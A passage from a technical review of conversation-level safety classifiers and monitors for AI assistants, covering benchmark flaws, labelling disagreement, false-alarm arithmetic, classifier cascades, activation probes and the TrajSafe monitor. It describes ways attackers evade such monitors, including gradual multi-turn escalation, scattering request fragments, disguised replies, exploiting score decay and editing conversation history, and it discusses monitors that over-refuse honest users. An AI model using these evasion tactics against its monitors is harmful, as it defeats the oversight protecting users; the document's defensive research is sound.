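Kim emphasises the first result, that Qwen3Guard's recall rose by 38.9 percentage points with hyphens while the average input shrank from 3,231 tokens to 173. The numbered list contains the same messages, but recall fell to 33.6% with that format. The amount of information in the transcript can't explain the difference, so it must come from how the model responded to the format or from how training went. Recall dropped for the other two guard models in every compressed format.

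Individual training runs also varied widely. With hyphens, Nemotron's recall was 42.6% in one run and 90.1% in another. Qwen3Guard's recall on full conversations was 54.9% in all three runs, which is surprising because each run used a different random seed. Its runs with hyphens used another set of seeds, so the two conditions can't be compared run by run. The comparison needs repeating before developers rely on it.

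The largest gap in the evidence is false alarms. Kim reports only recall on SafeDialBench, so a guard model that flagged every conversation would score 100%. The false-positive rates come from a much smaller test of Llama Guard, with 102 attacks, 93 harmless conversations and a single training run. Recall in that test was 98.0% in all three formats, and the false-positive rate was 1.1% (one conversation) with hyphens or numbers and 2.2% (two conversations) with code.

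Those are good results, but they come from the guard model that did worst on the larger benchmark. With hyphens, Llama Guard caught 98.0% of attacks in one test and 24.1% in the other. Qwen3Guard's 93.8% comes without a false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether the model got better at recognising attacks or just flagged more often.

The savings in training are also smaller than Kim's figures suggest. Kim calculates that Defensive M2S needs 93 times fewer training tokens, 169,153 instead of 15.7 million. But the 15.7 million includes 7.3 million tokens for generating assistant replies, which some datasets already contain. It is also based on a separate training example after every turn, while Defensive M2S gets only one per conversation.

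Kim's simplified calculation shows how much this matters. For ten exchanges with 100 tokens in each message, the full approach takes 21,000 tokens and Defensive M2S takes 1,000. If Defensive M2S also had an example after each user message, it would need

$$100\,(1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 5{,}500$$

tokens, and the advantage would fall from 21 times to about 4. A guard model that has to give early warnings would probably need those extra examples. In use, it would also have to reread the growing list after each user message, unless the software cached it.

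Kim keeps only the user's messages, arguing that they contain most of the evidence of harmful intent, but acknowledges that the replies can show when an assistant has begun to comply. In the Crescendo attacks that Sheta and colleagues generated, the harmful content was typically in the replies, so Defensive M2S would delete most of it.

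## How conversations are labelled and detectors tested

Gaps like the one between Kim's two results for Llama Guard are common in research on conversation-level classifiers, and often come from the test rather than the classifier. Researchers disagree about which conversations count as harmful, and the harmless conversations they use for comparison vary widely from study to study.

### One conversation, several labels

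Some conversations count as harmful under one labelling rule but not under another. In one example, a user asks an assistant to write a defamatory message about a coworker, the assistant refuses, and the user asks for help with a spreadsheet instead. In another, a user innocently asks for a summary of a public forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse aimed at a real person.

| A conversation is harmful if... | Refused request | Abusive summary |
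|---|---|---|
| the user sought prohibited help, whatever the reply | yes | no |
| the user manipulated the assistant into giving prohibited help | no | no |
| harmful material appeared anywhere in the conversation | no | yes |
| the newest user message is harmful | no | no |

Two Cisco researchers, Berlin and Swanda (2026), use similar examples in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* to argue for two separate labels in each category of harm. "Intent" means that someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and "content" means that harmful material appeared. A single label can't serve both a consumer chatbot and a company's security team. The chatbot may only need to keep harmful content away from users, while the security team may want a record of every harmful intent, including refused requests, so that it can find repeat abusers.

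An input-side classifier sometimes can't label conversations correctly when the labels depend on whether a jailbreak succeeded. Hu and colleagues count only successful jailbreaks in their training data, but at test time their detector doesn't see the assistant's final reply. Suppose two conversations are identical up to and including the last user message, and the assistant then complies for the first time in one and refuses in the other. The correct labels differ, but the detector receives the same text for both, so it must get one wrong.

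Their test set combines many existing datasets and keeps each one's definition of a jailbreak, so an attempt that the assistant refused could be labelled harmful in one part of the test set and harmless in another.

### How far people and models agree

The definition of each category also affects the label. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 items from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. Four definitions came from published safety policies and two were their own. They compared the six sets of labels with each other and with labels from human annotators. Any two sets differed on 0.3% to 2% of items for hate speech, and on 20.9% to 58.7% for non-violent crime.

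For example, Berlin and Swanda's detailed rules list piracy as a non-violent crime, which covers a request for a free copy of a copyrighted film. Llama Guard 3's definition of that category lists fraud, theft, drug offences and hacking but doesn't mention copyright, so a model using it could reasonably label the same request harmless.

Berlin and Swanda's remedy is to have a language model read a long "constitution" for each category before it labels a conversation. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines, including rulings on borderline cases. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. Under these rules, a request to write a bomb threat aimed at nobody in particular isn't harassment, although two of four human annotators labelled it as such.

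The table shows how often three raters did not all agree about intent, per 1,000 HarmBench items. The people and the language models used the same constitutions.

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For harassment, the difference is about two items out of 392. The large gap for non-violent crime may come mostly from one rule, since about 100 items resemble the request for a pirated film, which only one of the four annotators labelled a crime. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because the researchers had refined the constitutions by finding conversations on which language models disagreed and rewriting the unclear passages. HarmBench items are mostly short requests, so disagreement about long conversations could well be greater.

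On real chats from WildChat, the constitutions reduced disagreement between models by up to 57 times. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000, and with the constitution they disagreed in 0.4. But few real conversations come close to harassment. Berlin and Swanda sampled 200 conversations that an existing system suspected and 1,000 that it considered safe, then weighted the results to match real traffic, using a rate of 0.88% for harassment. With those weights, 0.4 per 1,000 means the models still disagreed on about 9 of the 200 suspected conversations.

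Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of the remaining disagreements and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a real rule from the constitution, and the choice between the rules depended on how suspicious the reader was of the user.

Labels can be consistent but wrong. The first version of the harassment constitution missed 65% of the HarmBench items that people considered harassment. Of the 26 missed items, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, which were missed because the rules excluded political criticism. Later revisions reduced the miss rate to 48%. Business Standard reports that a paper Anthropic published in November 2026 warns of similar problems with AI judges, which may overlook harmful information or rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning. If three models share such a flaw, they will all agree on the wrong label.

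### The turn at which harm begins

To test early detection, researchers need to specify when a conversation becomes harmful. This could be when a message first serves the harmful goal, when a careful reader would first be suspicious, or when a reply first gives prohibited help. These points may be several turns apart. Hu and colleagues note that the transition is hard to identify in gradual escalation, which takes 6 to 34 turns in their training data.

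CRA-Bench, a benchmark by Mishra and colleagues, records the turn at which the attack pattern starts. Suppose a user asks four ordinary questions, then three that each obtain part of a prohibited procedure, and finally asks the assistant to combine the parts. The recorded start is the fifth message. A detector that raised an alarm there would get credit for an early warning, even if the messages so far gave no good reason to suspect an attack.

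Researchers also measure detection speed differently. Albrethsen and colleagues counted the turns before DeepContext's first alarm, so lower is better, while Mishra and colleagues counted the turns remaining when the alarm came, so higher is better. On the original CRA-Bench, their recurrent network CRA-Net raised its first alarm with an average of 1.83 turns left, compared with 3.65 for the variant CRA-Net DA.

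At that threshold, CRA-Net DA flagged 29.2% of harmless conversations, compared with 0.8% for CRA-Net. This may be why it looks faster, since a detector that flags conversations readily tends to flag them early. A fair comparison would set each detector's threshold to flag the same share of harmless conversations, say 1%, and then report the share of harmful conversations each had caught by the second user message, the fourth, the sixth and so on. This would also count the harmful conversations a detector never catches.

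### How CoSafe rewards counting messages

In the CoSafe test of Mishra and colleagues' weighted sum, all 750 positive cases had three user messages and all 1,050 negative cases had one, so a detector could reach an AUROC of 1.0 just by counting user messages.

The negative cases weren't necessarily harmless. Many were direct attacks in a single message, labelled negative only because they didn't escalate gradually. GPT-4o-mini, which read the transcripts, had an AUROC of only 0.659. At a threshold that caught 90% of the positive cases, it also flagged 91.3% of the negative ones. It may have been right that many of these were unsafe. The benchmark therefore favoured a detector that just counted messages over a model that could recognise harmful requests.

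The weighted sum did well for much the same reason as the counter, since its drift signal has little to measure in a single exchange. Scores for the negative cases averaged 0.000 and reached at most 0.018, while those for the positive cases averaged 0.152. Removing the drift signal lowered the AUROC from 0.9999 to 0.79.

A threshold of 0.018 worked almost perfectly on CoSafe, but it flagged all 120 ordinary multi-turn chats taken from ShareGPT. Comparing only conversations of equal length within CoSafe wouldn't solve this problem, because no length includes both positive and negative cases.

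### CRA-Bench and its templates

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to remove the length difference. It has 600 harmful conversations and 600 harmless twins, all with eight user messages, so a detector that only counts messages does no better than guessing. Each twin also covers a similar topic to its harmful counterpart, so the subject alone shouldn't reveal the label. In one kind of attack they added later, for example, both users set up the same fictional persona, but one then requests harmful content and the other requests creative writing.

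Matching the conversations in these ways required synthetic text, which came from templates. The original benchmark's 9,600 user messages include only 1,197 distinct ones, and one message appears 200 times. The researchers assigned whole conversations to either training or testing, so the same sentences appear in both sets and a detector can score well by memorizing phrases.

Rewording the templates with GPT-4o-mini, which removed most of CRA-Net's advantage, increased the number of different user messages to 3,359 and reduced the most frequent one to 36 appearances. But new wording doesn't change the plan of each attack, so Mishra and colleagues also tested CRA-Net on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. It generalised poorly, though more varied training helped. Its average AUROC was 0.384 after training on two kinds of attack and 0.628 after training on four.

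CRA-Bench is also too easy to be useful for ranking models that read the full text. On the reworded version with five kinds of attack, the smallest Llama Guard 3 model had an AUROC of 0.996 and the smallest Qwen3Guard model had 0.992, even though neither had trained on the benchmark.

A separate transfer test used attacks written by people. It paired the 750 positive CoSafe conversations with 222 harmless ShareGPT chats that also had three user messages. Llama Guard 3's AUROC dropped to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard reached 0.997. CRA-Net, trained only on CRA-Bench, reached 0.919.

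That is a good ranking for a network trained on synthetic text, but the threshold chosen on CRA-Bench didn't transfer. At that threshold, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats, so a developer who relied on the AUROC could have deployed a detector that missed most attacks. Catching 90% of the attacks required a threshold that flagged 16.2% of the harmless chats.

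In the transfer test, the conversations have equal lengths, so a detector can't use length to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. However, all the harmful conversations came from CoSafe and all the harmless ones came from ShareGPT, so a detector could instead separate them partly by topic or writing style.

### Conflicting results for Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997 in the transfer test but an F1 of 0.51 in the DeepContext tests, where it caught only 36% of jailbreaks. The two tests differed in almost every respect.

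| | DeepContext test | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard version | 8 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
| Measure | F1 of 0.51 | AUROC of 0.997 |
| Text in the prompt | last five turns | full transcript |
| Harmful conversations | 210, from six datasets | 750, all from CoSafe |
| Harmless conversations | 800, from four other datasets | 222, all from ShareGPT |
| Length of harmful conversations | median of 7 turns | three user messages each |

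Some of the conflict may come from the measures, because F1 depends on the threshold and AUROC doesn't. If every jailbreak scored 0.4 and every harmless conversation scored 0.1, the AUROC would be 1.0, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every jailbreak.

The DeepContext figures allow a rough check on how much this could explain. A recall of 36% and a precision of 84% imply a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. Recall can't rise as the threshold gets stricter, so it must be 36% or less at every false-positive rate below 1.8%. The area above the curve is therefore at least

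$$0.018 \times (1 - 0.36) \approx 0.012,$$

which means that the AUROC on those conversations was at most about 0.988. A model could thus have an F1 of 0.51 and still rank conversations extremely well. That is the best case, though, and Qwen3Guard's actual AUROC in that test may have been much lower.

The other differences are harder to assess. Model size probably isn't the explanation, because the larger model did worse. The shorter window probably isn't either, because Qwen3Guard's F1 was also 0.51 when it received the full conversation in the DeepContext tests. The choice of conversations may matter more. CoSafe attacks use words such as "it" to refer to something mentioned earlier, so the harmful subject may well appear openly in the transcript, and ordinary ShareGPT chats are easy to distinguish from such attacks.

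The transfer result's AUROC of 0.997 also conflicts with its false-positive rate. Mishra and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of the harmless chats at the threshold that caught 90% of the attacks. If no stricter threshold reached 90% recall, the AUROC for the same set of scores could be at most 0.95, even with many tied scores. The 0.997 figure therefore needs an independent check.

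To settle the question, researchers would need to run both versions of Qwen3Guard on both sets of conversations with the same prompt, and report recall at a fixed false-positive rate as well as AUROC.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Even a detector with good figures on a sound test can produce mostly false alarms in use. Zscaler's hierarchical transformer, built by Hu and colleagues, has a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate, then

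$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The detector catches about 92 of them, but it also flags 2.8% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 2,797, so only about 3% of the conversations it flags are harmful.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 41.7% (the test set) | 95.9% |
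| 10% | 78.5% |
| 1% | 24.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

Every row uses the same detector. Its reported precision of 95.9% depends on more than 40% of the test conversations being jailbreaks.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in real use, which is unlikely. The test set deliberately includes harmless conversations that resemble attacks, so ordinary traffic could produce fewer false alarms, but checking after every user message could produce more.

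If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, with no loss of recall, for half of the alarms to be correct. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless conversations, the data are still consistent with a true rate of up to about $3/n$. That limit is 1.4% for the 222 harmless chats in the transfer test and 0.4% for DeepContext's 800. Supporting a rate below 0.09% would take about 3,300 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

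### What a sound test needs

A test needs hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that match the harmful ones in length and topic, however many easy harmless conversations it includes. Researchers should report the false-positive rate on hard negatives separately, because the average over all harmless conversations can be low even when this rate is high. Even careful matching can leave a clue to the label, such as the extra names in CRA-Bench's harmless conversations about historical figures. Researchers can look for such clues by testing simple rules, such as classifying by the number of messages or names, alongside the detector. If a simple rule does nearly as well, the detector's high score is weak evidence that it uses the meaning of the conversation.

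Some test sources should be absent from training, and each of these should supply both harmful and harmless conversations. Removing duplicates, as Hu and colleagues did, doesn't prevent a detector from learning the style of a dataset that appears in both the training and test data.

Tests also need real traffic, including conversations that are hard to classify. Mishra and colleagues estimated false alarms on 1,000 ShareGPT chats after removing those with known unsafe keywords. This filter may have disproportionately removed chats about medicine or computer security, where a detector is most likely to misjudge an honest user. GradSafe raised many false alarms on real chats, which shows that results on clean, machine-written data can be misleading.

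Labelling real traffic takes a lot of work when harm is rare. At a rate of 0.88%, finding 200 harassment cases in a random sample would mean labelling about 22,700 conversations. Berlin and Swanda sample suspected and apparently safe conversations separately, which reduces the number to 1,200. But this relies on an existing system to decide which conversations are suspicious. If that system misses a kind of attack that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 apparently safe conversations will probably contain no examples of it.

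Another limitation of recorded conversations is that the user can't react to the detector. If the detector blocks the fourth message, a real attacker might reword it or try another approach, but the recording continues unchanged. Cisco's tests of assistants, described earlier, show that adaptation matters. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that for more than half of the 15 models, attackers' success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points between single prompts and adaptive conversations. With Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, the rate went from about 18% to 73%. The ranking of the models also changed.

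According to Business Standard, Anthropic's November paper recommends testing a model by having another AI model play the user and respond to each of its answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. In one example, a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest the user wants to target vulnerable people.

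The paper is about assistants, but researchers could test an input-side classifier in the same way. The simulated user would learn when a message was blocked and could try again, and the researchers would record whether it eventually got prohibited help and how many turns that took. They would have to allow the simulated user the same number of turns against every classifier, because a longer conversation offers more chances to succeed.

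They would also need simulated users with honest purposes. The journalist Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. It also recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test configuration so others can reproduce the results. Simulated users may still behave differently from people, so human testers remain useful for finding approaches that the simulation misses.

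## Using conversation-level classifiers in a deployed system

Almost every conversation is harmless, so a company that runs a large conversation-level classifier on all its traffic spends most of the classifier's budget on harmless conversations. A cascade reduces this cost by using a fast classifier to check everything and a slower, more accurate one to check only what the fast one flags. The company still has to decide what an alarm should trigger, how long it should count against the user, and how much of the conversation to keep.

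### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the fast classifier on one conversation, $c_2$ the cost of running the slow one, and $e$ the share of conversations that the fast one passes on. The average cost is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

If the fast classifier has recall $R_1$ and the slow one flags a share $R_2$ of the harmful conversations that reach it, the cascade's recall is $R_1 R_2$. The false-positive rates multiply in the same way.

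Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful. The fast classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. The slow classifier costs 20 times as much to run. It flags 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the fast classifier | 90 | 4,995 |
| Flagged by both | 81 | 50 |

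The cascade uses an average of about 2 units of compute per conversation, compared with 20 for running the slow classifier on everything. Recall is 81%, and 62% of the final alarms are correct. Thousands of false alarms from the fast classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check. But the slow classifier never receives the conversations that the fast one doesn't flag, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the fast classifier's recall, $R_1$.

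This limit matters most when the fast classifier reads only the last message. In the earlier example, 10,000 conversations end with the same request for a list with quantities, and 10 of them are harmful. If no earlier message stands out either, the fast classifier can send all 10,000 to the slow classifier, which saves no compute, or send none, which lets all 10 harmful ones through. Making the slow classifier better at reading transcripts would not change this.

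Overt attacks are easier for the first classifier to flag, but the second still can't catch any that the first doesn't pass on. In the DeepContext tests, Llama Prompt Guard caught 60% of the jailbreaks and DeepContext caught 83%. If a developer used Prompt Guard at the same threshold to decide which conversations to send to DeepContext, the pair could catch at most 60%. To raise that limit, the developer could lower Prompt Guard's threshold or use a fast classifier that also receives some of the conversation history.

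### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's 2025 system checked the input and the output with separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in that design. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces, scattered them through harmless-looking text, and had the assistant reassemble them. Others had the assistant disguise its reply so that it looked harmless unless read with the request.

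The team therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the assistant's reply in the context of the preceding conversation. It checks the prompt before the reply begins, then checks again after every batch of new tokens. The team reused its ordinary input classifier for this, without special training. The new design used 50% more compute than the old one because a larger model now processed the replies.

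To reduce compute, the team added a fast classifier that uses about a third as much as the slow one, and set it to pass about 10% of traffic on to the slow one. If the fast classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the average is $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$ units, and the fast classifier accounts for 77% of that. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. An updated slow classifier alone would have used three times less than the original, so the cascade reduced compute by a further factor of only about 1.8.

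The final version uses a linear probe instead of the fast classifier. A probe makes its prediction from the assistant's activations, the internal numbers that the assistant computes anyway as it reads and writes. At token $t$, the probe's score is

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t),$$

where $a_t$ contains activations from every layer, and training sets $w$ and $b$. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

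A probe also avoids the main weakness of a last-message classifier. The assistant has already processed the conversation, so its activations at the newest token can carry information from earlier turns. The paper gives no separate results for attacks spread over many turns, so it is unclear how well this works for them.

Training the probe raises a problem that conversation-level classifiers share. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same text, ordinary training pushes the score for that text towards 50%, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight each position's error by

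$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}.$$

If three positions have average scores of −4, −4 and 3, their weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. Training then barely penalises the probe for low scores at the start of a harmful exchange, but it does penalise a high score anywhere in a harmless one.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs the slow classifier and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the slow classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or about 1 in 110 of those the slow classifier checked. The table compares the four systems, and its third column shows how many serious vulnerabilities human testers found per thousand attempts.

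| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the most convincing result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to about 0.05%. But Anthropic's later version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the drop from that version was about a third. The two-stage cascade refused fewer requests than the final system.

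The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. That result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the old design's rate. The assistants being attacked also differed between rounds, and the team changed some of the questions and the rewards. Still, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody had found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons.

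An exchange classifier waits for output, so if it flags a reply partway through, the user may already have read the useful part. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if it was flagged at any point in the reply, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text, but an attacker who controls the application can keep it.

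The company also pays to generate text that it then withholds. Once half a reply has appeared, the system can do little except stop. If a classifier flags the input instead, the system still has time to choose a different kind of reply.

### What an alarm should trigger

When a last-message classifier raises an alarm, the application can refuse the message that caused it. A conversation-level classifier may raise an alarm that no single message caused. For example, a user might ask for a private person's employer, then their neighbourhood, and then their working hours. The third question is no worse than the first two. Refusing it stops the user from completing a profile of the person, but an honest user may not understand why the application refused.

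The assistant could instead ask why the user needs the information. An honest user then has to send one more message, though a dishonest user can lie. The assistant could also give a narrower answer, such as how to contact the person through their employer. A company can also send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with many biology and cybersecurity requests. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that offers less help with a dangerous task.

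Human review is too slow to decide whether the next reply should go out, but it suits decisions about accounts or emergencies, where a mistake could do more damage. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI may contact the police about an imminent threat and may suspend or ban the account. Ending the session destroys an honest user's work, and an attacker can open another one.

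The choice should depend on how likely harm is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that helping a harmful user is 20 times as bad as refusing an honest one. Suppose also that a clarifying question bothers an honest user a tenth as much as a refusal does, and that it stops half of all harmful attempts. If the probability of harm is $q$, the expected costs are

$$\text{answer: } 20q, \qquad \text{ask: } 0.1(1-q) + 10q, \qquad \text{refuse: } 1-q.$$

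Answering is the best choice when $q$ is below about 1%, asking is best between 1% and 8.3%, and refusing is best above that. A developer who could only answer or refuse would start refusing at 4.8%. Asking saves some honest users from a refusal and adds a check on conversations that the developer would otherwise have let through.

### TrajSafe

Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe, a monitor with 3 billion parameters, to choose among responses like these. After each user message, it reads the conversation and may write an instruction that the software gives the assistant before the assistant replies. TrajSafe has twelve actions in five families.

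| Family | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Engage | answer normally, or add a caution |
| Probe | ask what the user means, what authority they have, or where the conversation is heading |
| Shape | answer in general terms, in part, or from a safer angle |
| Divert | suggest a safer goal, refer the user to a specialist, or refuse one part and offer related help |
| Hard refuse | refuse with a brief explanation |

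The default action in the first family, called "pass", adds no instruction.

In training, a simulated user pursues a goal that Guo and colleagues have labelled benign or malicious. TrajSafe doesn't see the label. At each turn, the software tries two alternative instructions and continues the conversation separately from each, so training can compare how they turn out. The reward for a finished conversation is

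$$R = 0.5\,(1-h) + 0.5\,s,$$

where $h$ is a harm score from 0 to 1 and $s$ measures whether TrajSafe intervened the right number of times. For a benign goal, $s$ is 1 with no interventions, but it falls to 0.24 with a single intervention in five turns. For a malicious goal, $s$ is 0 with no interventions and 1 with one or two, and each further one costs 0.3.

These numbers determine how readily the monitor intervenes. Suppose one intervention would turn a completely harmful outcome into a safe one. It would gain 1 point of reward if the goal is malicious and lose 0.38 if the goal is benign, so it raises the expected reward when the probability of malice is above about 28%. A third intervention raises the reward only if it reduces the harm score by more than 0.3. The reward also penalises the monitor for not intervening when the goal is malicious, even if the assistant would have refused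 anyway.

Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on 132 malicious and 146 benign goals from HarmAmp, all held out from training. They compared it with several guard models that read the same history and alerted the assistant when they flagged something. The table includes the guard model that reduced harm the most, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which checked only the user's side before each reply. "Harm" is the share of malicious conversations with a harmful reply, and "refusals" is the share of benign ones with an unnecessary refusal.

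| Assistant | Measure | No monitor | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 86.4% | 29.6% | 9.9% |
| | Refusals | 8.9% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harm | 42.4% | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| | Refusals | 21.2% | 62.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Harm | 14.4% | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| | Refusals | 12.3% | 53.4% | 15.1% |

With Llama, TrajSafe reduced the number of harmful conversations from 114 to 13 and added only four unnecessary refusals. It increased the average time per turn from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard increased it to 18.3.

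TrajSafe had an advantage because it was trained on other goals from the same benchmark. When Guo and colleagues built new conversations from AgentHarm, an unrelated collection of harmful tasks, the harm rate with Llama was 15.4% for TrajSafe and 32.7% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, so TrajSafe was still better, but by a smaller factor. The simulated users in all these tests followed prepared plans, and Guo and colleagues warn that real attackers may learn to evade the monitor.

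The refusal rate also misses some unhelpful responses to honest users, such as unnecessary questions and vague answers. TrajSafe often uses these softer actions instead of refusal when a user's goal is malicious. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, it intervened on 12.9% of questions to Llama. Accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%, but in some medical questions the monitor treated an exam case as a real patient and instructed the assistant to recommend a specialist.

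A reward that counts only harm can make a monitor far too cautious. *TRACE* trained a version of its defence with a single harm score that always counts a refusal as safe. Refusals on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose from 7.0% to 36.7%. That version was also trained without a set of harmless but sensitive-looking requests, so the reward may not account for the whole increase.

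### Recovering from an early alarm

A false alarm early in a conversation can affect the rest of it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a flagged request moves a conversation to a weaker model, the conversation stays there until the user switches back. Even then, the original request may trigger another alarm because it is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never wrote may cause a false alarm.

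Anthropic's automatic fallback for developers records which model answered and sends later requests straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic's reason is that the stronger model would predictably decline again, and each attempt costs money. But if a nurse's question about an overdose is wrongly flagged, the weaker model may also answer her unrelated question about her shifts.

How quickly a user recovers from a flagged message depends on how the classifier uses scores from earlier messages. Suppose one message scores 0.95 and the alarm threshold is 0.7. The table compares the maximum score with the decaying sum described earlier, which keeps 70% of the old total after each message.

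| Later messages | Maximum | Sum, if later messages score 0.05 | Sum, if later messages score 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

If the system uses the maximum message score, a user who crosses the threshold once stays above it for the rest of the conversation. With the decaying sum, a user who moves on to recipes drops below the threshold after two messages, but a nurse whose ordinary questions each score 0.25 stays above it for as long as the questions continue. Attackers can also exploit the decay by sending two harmless messages before continuing.

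A classifier that reads the text can do better, because it can consider whether the new message is related to the old one. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a parent sends five messages. The first and third ask for help with secretly monitoring a child's phone. The second asks about ordinary parental controls, and the last two are about discussing online safety openly and monitoring with the child's consent. TrajSafe intervened on the first and third messages and passed the others. This is a single example that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how reliably the monitor returns to passing harmless messages after it intervenes.

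An application could also store a reviewer's decision about an alarm. If the reviewer finds that the nurse's question was legitimate, the classifier could stop counting it while still checking what she asks next. Letting users delete or edit the message is simpler, and Anthropic notes that editing often helps, but an attacker can remove evidence the same way.

### What the conversation doesn't contain

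A user can ask for a person's employer in one chat and their working hours in another. Even a classifier that reads whole conversations will miss the combination if it judges each one separately. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one attempt to connect separate chats. A specially trained model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations, but only for a limited time and only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

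In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the rate of suitable responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves 70% of responses unsuitable, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Errors matter more in these summaries than in an ordinary alarm because a false note can carry over into a user's new conversation.

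Safety summaries don't help if an attacker uses several accounts, unless the company can link them. Even within one conversation, a developer's application that supplies the history can leave out turns that caused an alarm or replace them with an innocent summary. Anthropic's record of which model answered contains a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier text, instead of the text itself. This protects privacy, but changing the text normally changes the hash, so the system would probably treat an edited history as a new conversation.

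Even the whole conversation may not reveal a purpose that the user never states. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. If a vaccine researcher and someone developing a weapon write the same messages, a classifier that reads only the conversation must give both the same score.

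Anthropic responded to this ambiguity by blocking almost all biology requests to Claude Fable 5 at launch and sending them to a weaker model. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced how often requests were sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The classifier still blocks requests in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve either purpose. Anthropic is developing a way to give verified researchers access for these requests, using evidence about the person that the conversation can't provide.

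### The privacy cost of keeping more

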